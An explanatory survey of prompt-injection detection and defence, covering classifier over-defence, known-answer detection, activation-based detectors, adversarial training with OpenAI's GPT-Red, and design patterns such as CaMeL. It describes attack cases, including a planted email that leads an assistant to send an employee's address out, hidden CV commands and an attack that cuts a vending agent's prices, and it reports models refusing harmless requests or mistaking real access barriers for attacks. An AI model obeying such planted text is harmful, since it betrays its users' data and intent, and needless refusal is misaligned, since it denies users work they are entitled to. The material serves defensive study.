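Some classifiers label harmless sentences malicious when they contain words common in injections, a tendency *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls over-defence. For example, some flag a programmer's question, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", because "ignore" appears so often in the attacks they learned from.

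They built a test for it called NotInject. First they ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, and calculated for each word *w*

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*ᵇ(*w*) − *R*ᵐ(*w*),

where *R*ᵇ is its rank among the harmless texts and *R*ᵐ its rank among the malicious ones. A large difference means that the word is much more typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had nothing to do with injection. Finally, a language model wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining words, 113 each with one, two and three of them, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

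Meta's first Prompt Guard passed three of these 339 sentences (0.88%). ProtectAI's classifier passed 56.64%, not much better than chance. Llama Guard 3, a larger model for screening harmful content, passed 99.71% but detected only 28.28% of real attacks, so its high pass rate alone doesn't show that it screens well.

Li and Liu designed their own classifier, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), to reduce false alarms triggered by individual words. After training it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, they fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it passed rose from 64.31% to 87.32%, and its detection rate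 rose from 75.95% to 77.39%. A more conventional remedy achieved a similar gain on NotInject but lowered detection by ten points. GPT-4o, used as a detector, did about as well as PIGuard on both measures but took nearly eight seconds per text, compared with 15 milliseconds for PIGuard.

Over-defence has become less severe since then. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several newer safety classifiers. Granite flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one suspicious word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 3.54% of the latter, and LLaDA-Guard flagged no sentences. Li and Liu warn that the NotInject sentences may not represent specialised fields such as medicine and finance, and Liu's independent re-tests of PIGuard and other detectors on agents' tool outputs produced less favourable results.

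### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

A detector can also use a model's susceptibility to injected commands as a test. Before the bakery's assistant reads Penrose's page, the software draws a random string of seven characters. It instructs a second model to repeat the string once and ignore the text that follows, then pastes in the page. The second model returns the string unless a command in the page diverts it, so the software flags the page if the string is missing from the reply. Penrose cannot write the right answer into the page because the software draws a new string for each check.

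As a rule, the detector flags a text *x* if

*k* ∉ *g*(*s* ‖ *x*),

where *k* is the secret string, *s* the instruction to repeat it, *g* the second model's reply, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method, known-answer detection, the most effective of the detectors then available, though still insufficient.

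The method has an odd weakness, which is that the second model may be too hard to fool. A command that diverts the working model but leaves the second model undisturbed goes unnoticed. In response, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained the second model to be easier to divert. They alternated between two steps. In one, a simulated attacker who knew the detector produced manipulated texts intended to escape it and still mislead the working model. In the other, they adjusted the second model to minimise

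−(average loss on manipulated texts) + *β* × (average loss on clean texts).

The loss is small when the model returns the secret string. The first term rewards the model for failing to return the string when a text contains an injection, and the second rewards it for returning the string when the text is clean. *β* sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 manipulated texts across seven language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection. It flagged almost no clean texts in any experiment and missed at most 7% of any kind of attack. Plain known-answer detection missed up to 21% of some attacks and flagged up to 10% of clean texts on one task.

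DataSentinel works less well when the attacker wants the model to do the same task but reach a different result. A spammer, for example, can word a message so that a spam filter classifies it as harmless, without giving the filter any new instruction. The second model has no competing command and returns the string as usual. The slanted buyer's guide in the bakery's case would probably pass for the same reason.

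The test can also flag harmless text, especially when developers apply it to text that is supposed to contain instructions. When Wang and colleagues used DataSentinel to screen users' requests to a recipe assistant, it flagged 37 to 40% of the harmless ones. The test therefore suits web pages and documents better than messages from users. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection also has a more fundamental problem, a structural weakness that further training cannot easily fix.

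### Reading the model's internal activity

The detectors described so far examine a text or a second model's reply to it, but others examine the internal workings of the model that performs the task. One of these, Attention Tracker, which Kuo-Han Hung and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training and no second model. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Hung and colleagues observed that a successful injection shifts attention away from the original instruction and towards the planted one. Attention Tracker therefore adds up the attention that selected parts of the model give to the original instruction, and flags the input if the total is too low.

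In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the detector's results depended heavily on the model. It missed at most 5.33% of any kind of attack on Llama 3.1, but more than 20% of some kinds on two versions of Qwen2.5. *PIShield* (2025) also builds a detector from a model's internal features.

Wang and colleagues designed PVDetector to check requests against an agent's stated purpose. It is meant for agents with a narrow job, such as a recipe assistant whose system prompt forbids other subjects. They noticed that such an agent, when tricked into explaining why people should recycle, first said that the topic was outside its role. They reasoned that the model's internal state might reflect this conflict even when the attack succeeded.

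To find that trace, they paired 30 forbidden requests with 30 permitted ones, such as how to make a cake. They ran each request through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes, at the last token. For each layer they then calculated

*v* = average of (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻),

where *h*⁺ is the activation for a forbidden request and *h*⁻ the activation for a permitted one. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds roughly to "this breaks the rules". When they translated these directions back into vocabulary, they found words such as "sorry", "unable" and "irrelevant".

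When a new request arrives, PVDetector measures how far its activation *h* lies along that direction:

*score* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖.

PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two sets of examples, and flags the request if the total passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues used 100 harmless requests to set the threshold so that PVDetector flagged no more than 1% of them. On new requests to the recipe assistant, across three models, it flagged 0.34 to 2.68% of the harmless ones and missed at most 0.33% of the attacks of any one kind. The check runs while the model processes the request, so it adds little time.

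These results are strong, but they cover only attacks that the attacker submitted as a user and that requested something outside the agent's job. A hidden line in a CV, by contrast, asks the recruitment assistant to approve a candidate, which is part of its job. The directions also do not always carry over between agents. When Wang and colleagues used the recipe assistant's directions for a travel planner, or the reverse, PVDetector missed about a quarter of one kind of attack on Llama 3.1. PVDetector also lacks one of screening's main advantages, because developers who reach a model only through a company's online service usually cannot read the activations it needs.

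### Judges that know what the user asked for

A planted command may call for an ordinary action, so a classifier given only the text cannot always tell whether the user wanted it. A general language model can act as a judge instead, with both the text and the user's request in its prompt.

Liu tested two judges of this kind, built on open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to say whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the judges detected 54 to 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks. Neither was specifically trained for the task, and the best dedicated classifiers did better.

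The wording of the question put to the judge matters a great deal. Liu's question was about actions. On a third benchmark, the judge based on Qwen2.5 caught 61 to 69% of attacks in programming tasks but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The command on Penrose's page is of the second kind, since the manager did ask for a comparison of mills. Liu did not try other questions, so a better one might catch more of these injections, perhaps with more false alarms.

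The open-source LlamaFirewall toolkit includes Agent Alignment Checks, which inspect an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal (The Hacker News, 2025). Combining these checks with Prompt Guard 2 produced the fall to 1.75% that Chennabasappa and colleagues report. AlignSentinel (2026) uses attention to separate instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a tool's description with its code.

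### Writing new rules as attacks appear

A language model takes seconds to judge a text, while a rule takes less than a millisecond, and most of the text an agent reads is harmless. CAITLYN therefore applies its rules first and blocks the text if any rule fires with enough confidence. Otherwise it sends the text to a judge model in two parallel calls with different guidance, and blocks the text if either answer is "malicious".

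CAITLYN also has a slower process for adding rules. When an attack gets through, a language model drafts a new rule to cover it, using the missed text and similar known attacks. The software tests the draft on a set of attacks and a set of harmless texts, while a second model reviews it. If the draft misses the attack or flags too much harmless text, the first model writes another using that feedback. Once a draft passes, CAITLYN adds it to the rules.

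On AgentDojo, CAITLYN reduced the attack success rate to zero for four of five agents and to 0.4% for the fifth. An ordinary judge model did equally well, so this test gives little evidence of whether CAITLYN's extra components help. On a benchmark that puts the attack in the user's own message, CAITLYN held the success rate to between 2.1 and 5.8%, while the best result for any other defence was 15.8%. But it also raised more false alarms, blocking 12.9 to 19.4% of harmless conversations on another benchmark, compared with at most 9.7% for the judge models.

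Liang and colleagues also wrote a set of unfamiliar attacks, hidden in material such as altered supplier contacts and redirected download addresses. These attacks succeeded 72.5 to 80% of the time against every defence with fixed rules, including CAITLYN before any learning. CAITLYN then added four checks based on the attacks it had missed, and the success rate fell to between 38.5 and 39.5% on the three agents tested.

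That drop overstates how well the checks generalise, because CAITLYN had learned from misses in the same set. In a stricter experiment, Liang and colleagues introduced nine families of attack one after another and set aside half of the 200 cases for testing. The detection rate on those cases rose from 16% to 30%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 1.6%. When CAITLYN received the misses from all nine families at once, it wrote no acceptable checks.

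The better argument for this design is that it can be repaired quickly. Liang and colleagues let an attacker see the four checks and rewrite 113 blocked attacks, with up to five tries for each. The attacker got 38 of them through. One more round of learning blocked all 38 but raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%.

### OpenAI's objection

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026), OpenAI argued that screening looks for the wrong thing. Early attacks, according to OpenAI, could be as crude as a direct instruction to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models learned to resist these, attackers turned to social engineering, the methods fraudsters use on people.

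OpenAI gives an example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, of an email to an office worker about a company restructuring. It has a friendly opening and a list of mostly routine tasks, such as finishing job descriptions and checking a budget. But the email also asks for an employee's name and address, states that the worker's assistant has full authority to process such records, and tells the assistant to submit them to an outside address that sounds like a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked in 50% of tests.

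The email doesn't tell the assistant to disregard its instructions, so it avoids the pattern that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to find. Whether it is an attack depends on facts outside the text, such as whether the worker asked for these materials and whether the compliance system exists. OpenAI concludes that spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting "a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. It says that systems that sort inputs into attacks and ordinary text do not usually catch fully developed attacks.

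OpenAI gives no detection rates to support this, and the 50% measures how often the assistant complied, not how often a detector failed. But other results support the claim. The rules that caught 92% of open overrides caught fewer than half of the subtler attacks, and every fixed defence in Liang and colleagues' tests let through most of the attacks disguised as business records.

Meta and OpenAI give different accounts of which attacks fool a model. Meta argued for its first detector on the grounds that the elaborate prompts which defeat a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect, because they look so strange. If so, the detector works best on the attacks the model is least able to resist. OpenAI describes attacks that fool the model because they look ordinary, and these are likely to fool the detector too. Meta meant jailbreaks and OpenAI meant planted text, so both may be right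 about the attacks they describe. OpenAI's account is more relevant to an agent that reads strangers' mail.

### The defenders' reply

Few defenders claim that screening is enough. Meta presents LlamaFirewall as one layer among several, and OpenAI concludes that defence "cannot rely only on filtering inputs", which leaves room for filters. A detector that stops only crude attacks still keeps those attacks from the model, and different detectors can catch attacks that others miss. Munirathinam tested this on 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. A detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style caught none of the 30. A system that combined it with the rules and the method borrowed from biology caught 73%.

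Defenders also reply that a detector can be given the context OpenAI says is missing. If the user asked only for a summary of emails, a judge that is given this request can use it to flag an instruction to send an employee's address elsewhere. Liu's judges show that this can work without special training. But when Liu also gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier built for agents, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% and its false alarms increased. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the classifier may not have been trained for it.

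The user's request can also be too vague to show whether the user would want an action. *AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to handle requests for a report. Someone outside the company asks for a copy. Sending it fits the task and uses the expected tool, and is wrong only because this user wants to approve any sharing outside the company but never said so. OpenAI's example has the same problem, because the user had asked the assistant to look into a new employee process.

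Their system, AgentAntibody, learns such limits from experience. When a user reports that an action resulted from an attack, it saves a general description of the text's goal, the persuasion tactic used and the text's relation to the task, without names or addresses. It also records exceptions when the user reports a false alarm. If a later text matches a saved description, the system can remove the passage, block one action, change the plan or ask the user to confirm. Starting with nothing saved, it had let through 35.0% of attacks after the first five and 6.1% after 80. It learns partly from those early attacks, and it can learn from a successful one only if the user notices it.

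## The case for training models to know whose instructions count

The model doing the task already has the user's request, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, whereas a detector can consider the user's request only if the software passes it on. Many model developers therefore look for a lasting fix in the model itself, which should weigh an instruction by who gave it. A careful clerk who opens a stranger's letter asking for the payroll files can ignore the request without checking it against a list of suspicious phrases, because the stranger has no authority over payroll.

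OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released that September, lists resistance to prompt injection among the things the model is trained for, with the aim of "judgment that generalizes to new situations". If this works, the recruitment firm loses less than it would with a detector, because the model can ignore the hidden line in a CV and still score the rest, while a filter may remove the whole document. The protection also comes with the model, so it reaches small firms that would never set up a filter. But a firm that rents its model and finds a weakness has to wait for the next version.

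Training also has to overcome the tendency that Ye and colleagues found, for a passage's style to outweigh its role label.

### Marking outside text

The earliest methods changed only the prompt, not the model. A developer puts delimiters, such as a row of quotation marks, around a web page and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to read. The delimiters are ordinary text, so an attacker who guesses them can copy them.

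In March 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed *spotlighting*, which spreads the mark throughout the outside text. In one version, the software replaces every space with an unusual character, so a CV reads "five^years^of^experience", and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text of this form. In another, the software converts the text into a code that a capable model can still read. An attacker cannot leave the mark out, because the software adds it after the text arrives. On GPT models, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% against a fixed set of attacks.

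Spotlighting requires few resources and works with a model accessed through a provider's API. But it only marks which text came from outside, and the model must still act on those marks. The next step was to train models to do so.

### Training on a ranking

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy* in April 2024. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in tool output. They also generated two kinds of training examples.

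In some training examples, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked one, and the model should follow both. For example, a developer sets up an assistant for comparing suppliers, and the user asks for the answer in French. In the other examples, the two instructions conflict, and the model is trained to give the answer it would have given if the lower-ranked instruction had never appeared. If a supplier's page contains a planted command, the model should compare the suppliers as usual.

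Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. The model resisted attacks better, including some kinds not covered in its training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests. OpenAI has since made such a ranking part of its models' training, and the order of authority in gpt-oss is a later version of it.

A ranking determines which instruction a model should follow, but the model first has to recognise that a piece of text is an instruction and that it conflicts with another. A slanted buyer's guide contains no instruction, so there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve. A poisoned system prompt does contain instructions, but the ranking gives them priority.

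### Training on clean and contaminated prompts

Sizhe Chen and colleagues tried a more direct approach with StruQ, also in 2024. Their software uses reserved marker tokens to separate the instruction from the data in the prompt, and deletes those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. They then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on both clean prompts and prompts with a command planted in the data. When there was a planted command, the correct output was still the answer to the original instruction.

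SecAlign, from the same group later that year, also shows the model the wrong answer. Suppose the instruction is to score a CV, and the CV belongs to a candidate without the required licence but has an added line asking for approval. The training example pairs this prompt with a preferred reply, "Does not meet the requirements: no licence", and a rejected reply, "Approved for interview". Training minimises

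loss = −log *σ*(*β* × (*G* − *B*)),

where *G* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the preferred reply has become since training began, and *B* is the same for the rejected reply. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly a given change counts. At the start, *G* and *B* are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply becomes ten times likelier and the rejected one a tenth as likely, then with *β* at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49. StruQ rewards only the correct reply, while SecAlign also pushes the hijacked one down.

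A program can generate the training examples by taking an instruction from one ordinary example, planting it in the data of another, and using the answer to the planted instruction as the rejected reply. Chen and colleagues reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in training. In 2025 they worked with Meta on Meta SecAlign, a pair of open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with a separate role for untrusted input.

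Later tests of the smaller model, Meta SecAlign 8B, were much less favourable. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note that earlier benchmarks mostly use texts of tens to a few hundred tokens, while a real CV, paper or email thread may run to thousands. They generated 100 long documents for each of four tasks (reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails) and planted commands in them. Attacks on the model have success rates close to 0% on the earlier benchmarks, but on the long papers an attack that combines several familiar tricks succeeded every time.

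Liu and colleagues suggest that the planted command is harder to resist or detect when it makes up only a small part of the input. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less as a system message the further into the prompt it appears, which may be part of the explanation. The model had learned to resist planted commands in short texts, but that resistance did not carry over to long ones.

They also tested planted text that claims to come from someone in authority, such as a hiring manager or a senior engineer. On an undefended Llama model of the same size, this worked in 87% of code reviews and 70% of email summaries, compared with at most 34% and 25% for the older tricks. Anyone can sign a message as the manager, so a model that weighs instructions by who gave them has to identify the source by the channel the text came through.

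### Training against an automated attacker

Fine-tuning on a few attack patterns risks teaching a model to resist only those patterns. Adversarial training instead exposes the model to attacks that keep changing. Companies already pay people to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming, but people work too slowly to supply the number and variety of attacks that training needs.

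OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) describes a model built to do this work. GPT-Red learns to attack by self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defending models. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends a text, observes the reply and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, because otherwise they could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

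OpenAI trained its attacker model, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red inside the company to keep its skills away from real attackers.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt test scenarios from a 2025 study by Dziemian and colleagues. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Human testers and GPT-Red separately attacked GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. These percentages count scenarios rather than attempts, and a program can try many more texts than a person. The result is still a warning about human testing, because the testers missed most of the weaknesses that GPT-Red found in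 these scenarios.

GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### The change between generations

OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its weaker predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.3. An early version found a type of direct attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The same type succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

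OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also gives scores, where 1 is perfect, on two older tests that plant known attacks in tool output. One covers connectors, which link the model to outside services. The other uses stronger attacks on web search and calls to other tools.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
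| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-Red explains at most part of this improvement. The largest gain on connectors came with GPT-5.2, before OpenAI had used any of these attackers to train a production model. The later gains on the harder test fit OpenAI's account better, though the models changed in many other ways at the same time.

In August, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red itself, which controls a single message in each test. In the direct test, GPT-Red acts as the user. In the indirect test, it controls a tool's output and tries to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks.

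The 0.05% figure therefore covers only attacks by users against the developer. The CV with a hidden line is an example of an indirect attack, and the rate in the indirect test was about 75 times as high. One likely reason is that developers often state in the system prompt what is forbidden, while an agent reading a stranger's email has to work out from the user's request which actions fall outside it.

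Eight weeks after GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.21% of the indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. The failure rate on direct attacks fell to 0.01%. OpenAI retired the two older tests because recent models score too close to the maximum.

The cheaper models that most people use did not improve as much. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna, the model for free accounts, resisted 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October launch of GPT-6 in ChatGPT. If the test stayed the same, Luna's failure rate rose from 2.94% in the previous generation to 4.20%.

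A model trained on an attacker's work has an advantage when that attacker tests it, even in new scenarios. Another OpenAI test gives an idea of how much this may matter. An agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board whose posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve access it should not approve. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, although it had failed on only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Training against GPT-Red had therefore left a large gap in its defences, though 52% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board to provoke such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra followed the posts in none of its runs.

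### Why the companies' figures cannot be compared

According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists a success rate of 0.41% for an adaptive attacker in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic published separate results for four kinds of agent. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against one kind succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

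OpenAI and Anthropic both use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The version for GPT-6 Astra has 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, released in June, had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

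| Model | Attack | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red as the user | Successful attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red through a tool | Successful attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red through a tool | Successful attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacker in coding tasks | Success rate, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
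| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks on one of four kinds of agent | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The rates in this table, 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, are not evidence that Astra is twice as safe, because they come from different tests. OpenAI's figure comes from an attacker that the company trained against its own models and also used to harden them. Anthropic's comes from a different attacker in a different kind of task, and coding may be easier or harder to defend than reading email. Even for a single model, the rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios and whether extra safeguards are running. For Opus 4.6, such safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

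The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published a *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A buyer choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 would need one tester to run the same attacks on all three, with the same number of attempts and the safeguards customers get.

### What a 3% rate means over many attempts

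Critics of this approach object that a low rate is not a guarantee, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 3%, close to the indirect rates for GPT-5.6, an attacker passes an even chance at the 23rd attempt.

| Attempts | At 3% per attempt | At 0.21% per attempt |
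|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 50 | 78% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 19% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 34% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, which is rarely true. Suppose a model always fails in 3 scenarios out of 100 and never fails in the other 97. Its average failure rate is 3%, but an attacker facing one of the 97 would fail in all of a thousand attempts. Real scenarios differ less sharply in difficulty, but the differences still make the formula overstate the risk.

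Single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would make success almost certain. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, about what eight independent attempts would achieve.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, and outside tests have found much higher success rates with adaptive attackers than with fixed lists of attacks. A developer's own rate may also be wrong for someone else's attacks. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rates against GPT-Red would imply a 44% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% on GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan's benchmark gave 27.0% and 8.5%.

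Whether the successes are independent hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care who falls for the trick. If the attacker sends the same message to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and it works on 3% of them, the expected number of victims is 300, even if the successes are correlated. With a success rate of 0.21%, the expected number falls to 21.

### The developers' reply

OpenAI does not present training as a guarantee. It plans to keep using GPT-Red alongside human and outside testers, further safeguards around the model and real-time monitoring. With these layers in place, a lower attack success rate helps even if it isn't zero. At 0.21%, an attacker needs about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success, and monitoring could catch the attack at each failure. This argument is strong for an attacker who has to keep probing one company's agent, but weaker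 for one who sends 10,000 emails and makes only one attempt on each victim.

The developers also point to the trend. OpenAI describes a cycle in which today's models help make the next ones more robust, and expects stronger attackers to keep improving the defenders. The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% in eight weeks supports this, as does Astra's result on the message board. However, the results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna suggest the gains may reach smaller models slowly or not at all.

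Making a model more resistant to injection could also make it less useful, since a model that does less is harder to attack. OpenAI says it checked for this and found GPT-5.6's general abilities unaffected, with no sign that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests. A subtler problem has since appeared in how models treat genuine barriers, such as an access-denied message, which reach an agent through the same channel as a planted command. OpenAI tests whether models respect these barriers, and it says the GPT-6 models sometimes mistook them for prompt injections. A model trained to distrust tool output has to learn to ignore planted commands while still respecting genuine barriers.

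Attacks that still succeed can do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow. An assistant that can only read CVs can produce a wrong score, while one that can also send email can leak the applicants' personal details.

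## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Some security specialists focus on what an agent is allowed to do. They assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they design the surrounding software to keep the resulting harm small.

The argument uses an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy. Suppose an office print server has permission to read every file so that it can print them. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it, and the server does. The clerk has used the server's authority without breaking into anything. Engineers can fix this by making the server check the clerk's permissions before it prints.

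David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers can fix an ordinary program by adding the missing check, but a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so he thinks they can only reduce the risk. He recommends assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and limiting the damage with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

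### Lowering the model's privileges

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job candidate can submit an application to a recruitment firm but cannot read other applicants' files or send mail from the firm's account. The firm's model shouldn't be able to do those things either while the candidate's CV is in its prompt. A hidden instruction in the CV to do them then has no effect, even if the model tries to follow it.

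The rule is hard to apply when users want an assistant to act on what it reads. To answer a customer's email, for example, the assistant may need to search the user's mailbox, which the customer has no right to do. An agent also keeps most of what it reads in its prompt, so opening one CV would restrict it for the rest of the task. Developers can avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that holds the privileges.

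### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so they propose agents that do less. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this or something close to it.

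| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
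| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | The values the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | The values the program handles |
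| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce pattern for the recruitment firm. A separate model reads each CV and returns only a few fixed items, such as years of experience and whether the candidate has a degree. Another program then ranks the candidates on those items. A command hidden in a CV can improve that candidate's entry but cannot change anyone else's.

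Fixing the plan in advance is not always enough, because tools that are harmless alone can do harm when combined. An agent whose plan is only to find and move files might still move confidential ones to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend using several design patterns together.

### One request through CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw in his design that CaMeL corrects. The planning model never sees untrusted text, but the reading model does. An attacker can make the reading model return a false value, such as the wrong email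 address, and the planning model would then send a document to the wrong person.

CaMeL adds labels that record where each value came from. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The request passes through five steps.

1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has the reading model find Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
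2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. The user's policy always allows this. The interpreter labels the email as a possible source of untrusted text.
3. The reading model receives the email and looks for the address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer. Because the answer came from the email, it gets the same label.
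5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one the user's policies already trust, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a planted command to delete the inbox and a false address for Bob. The command does nothing, because the program has no line that deletes anything and the planning model never reads the email. The false address may well fool the reading model, and it has the right form. But it isn't on the trusted list, so the reminder doesn't go out unless the user approves it.

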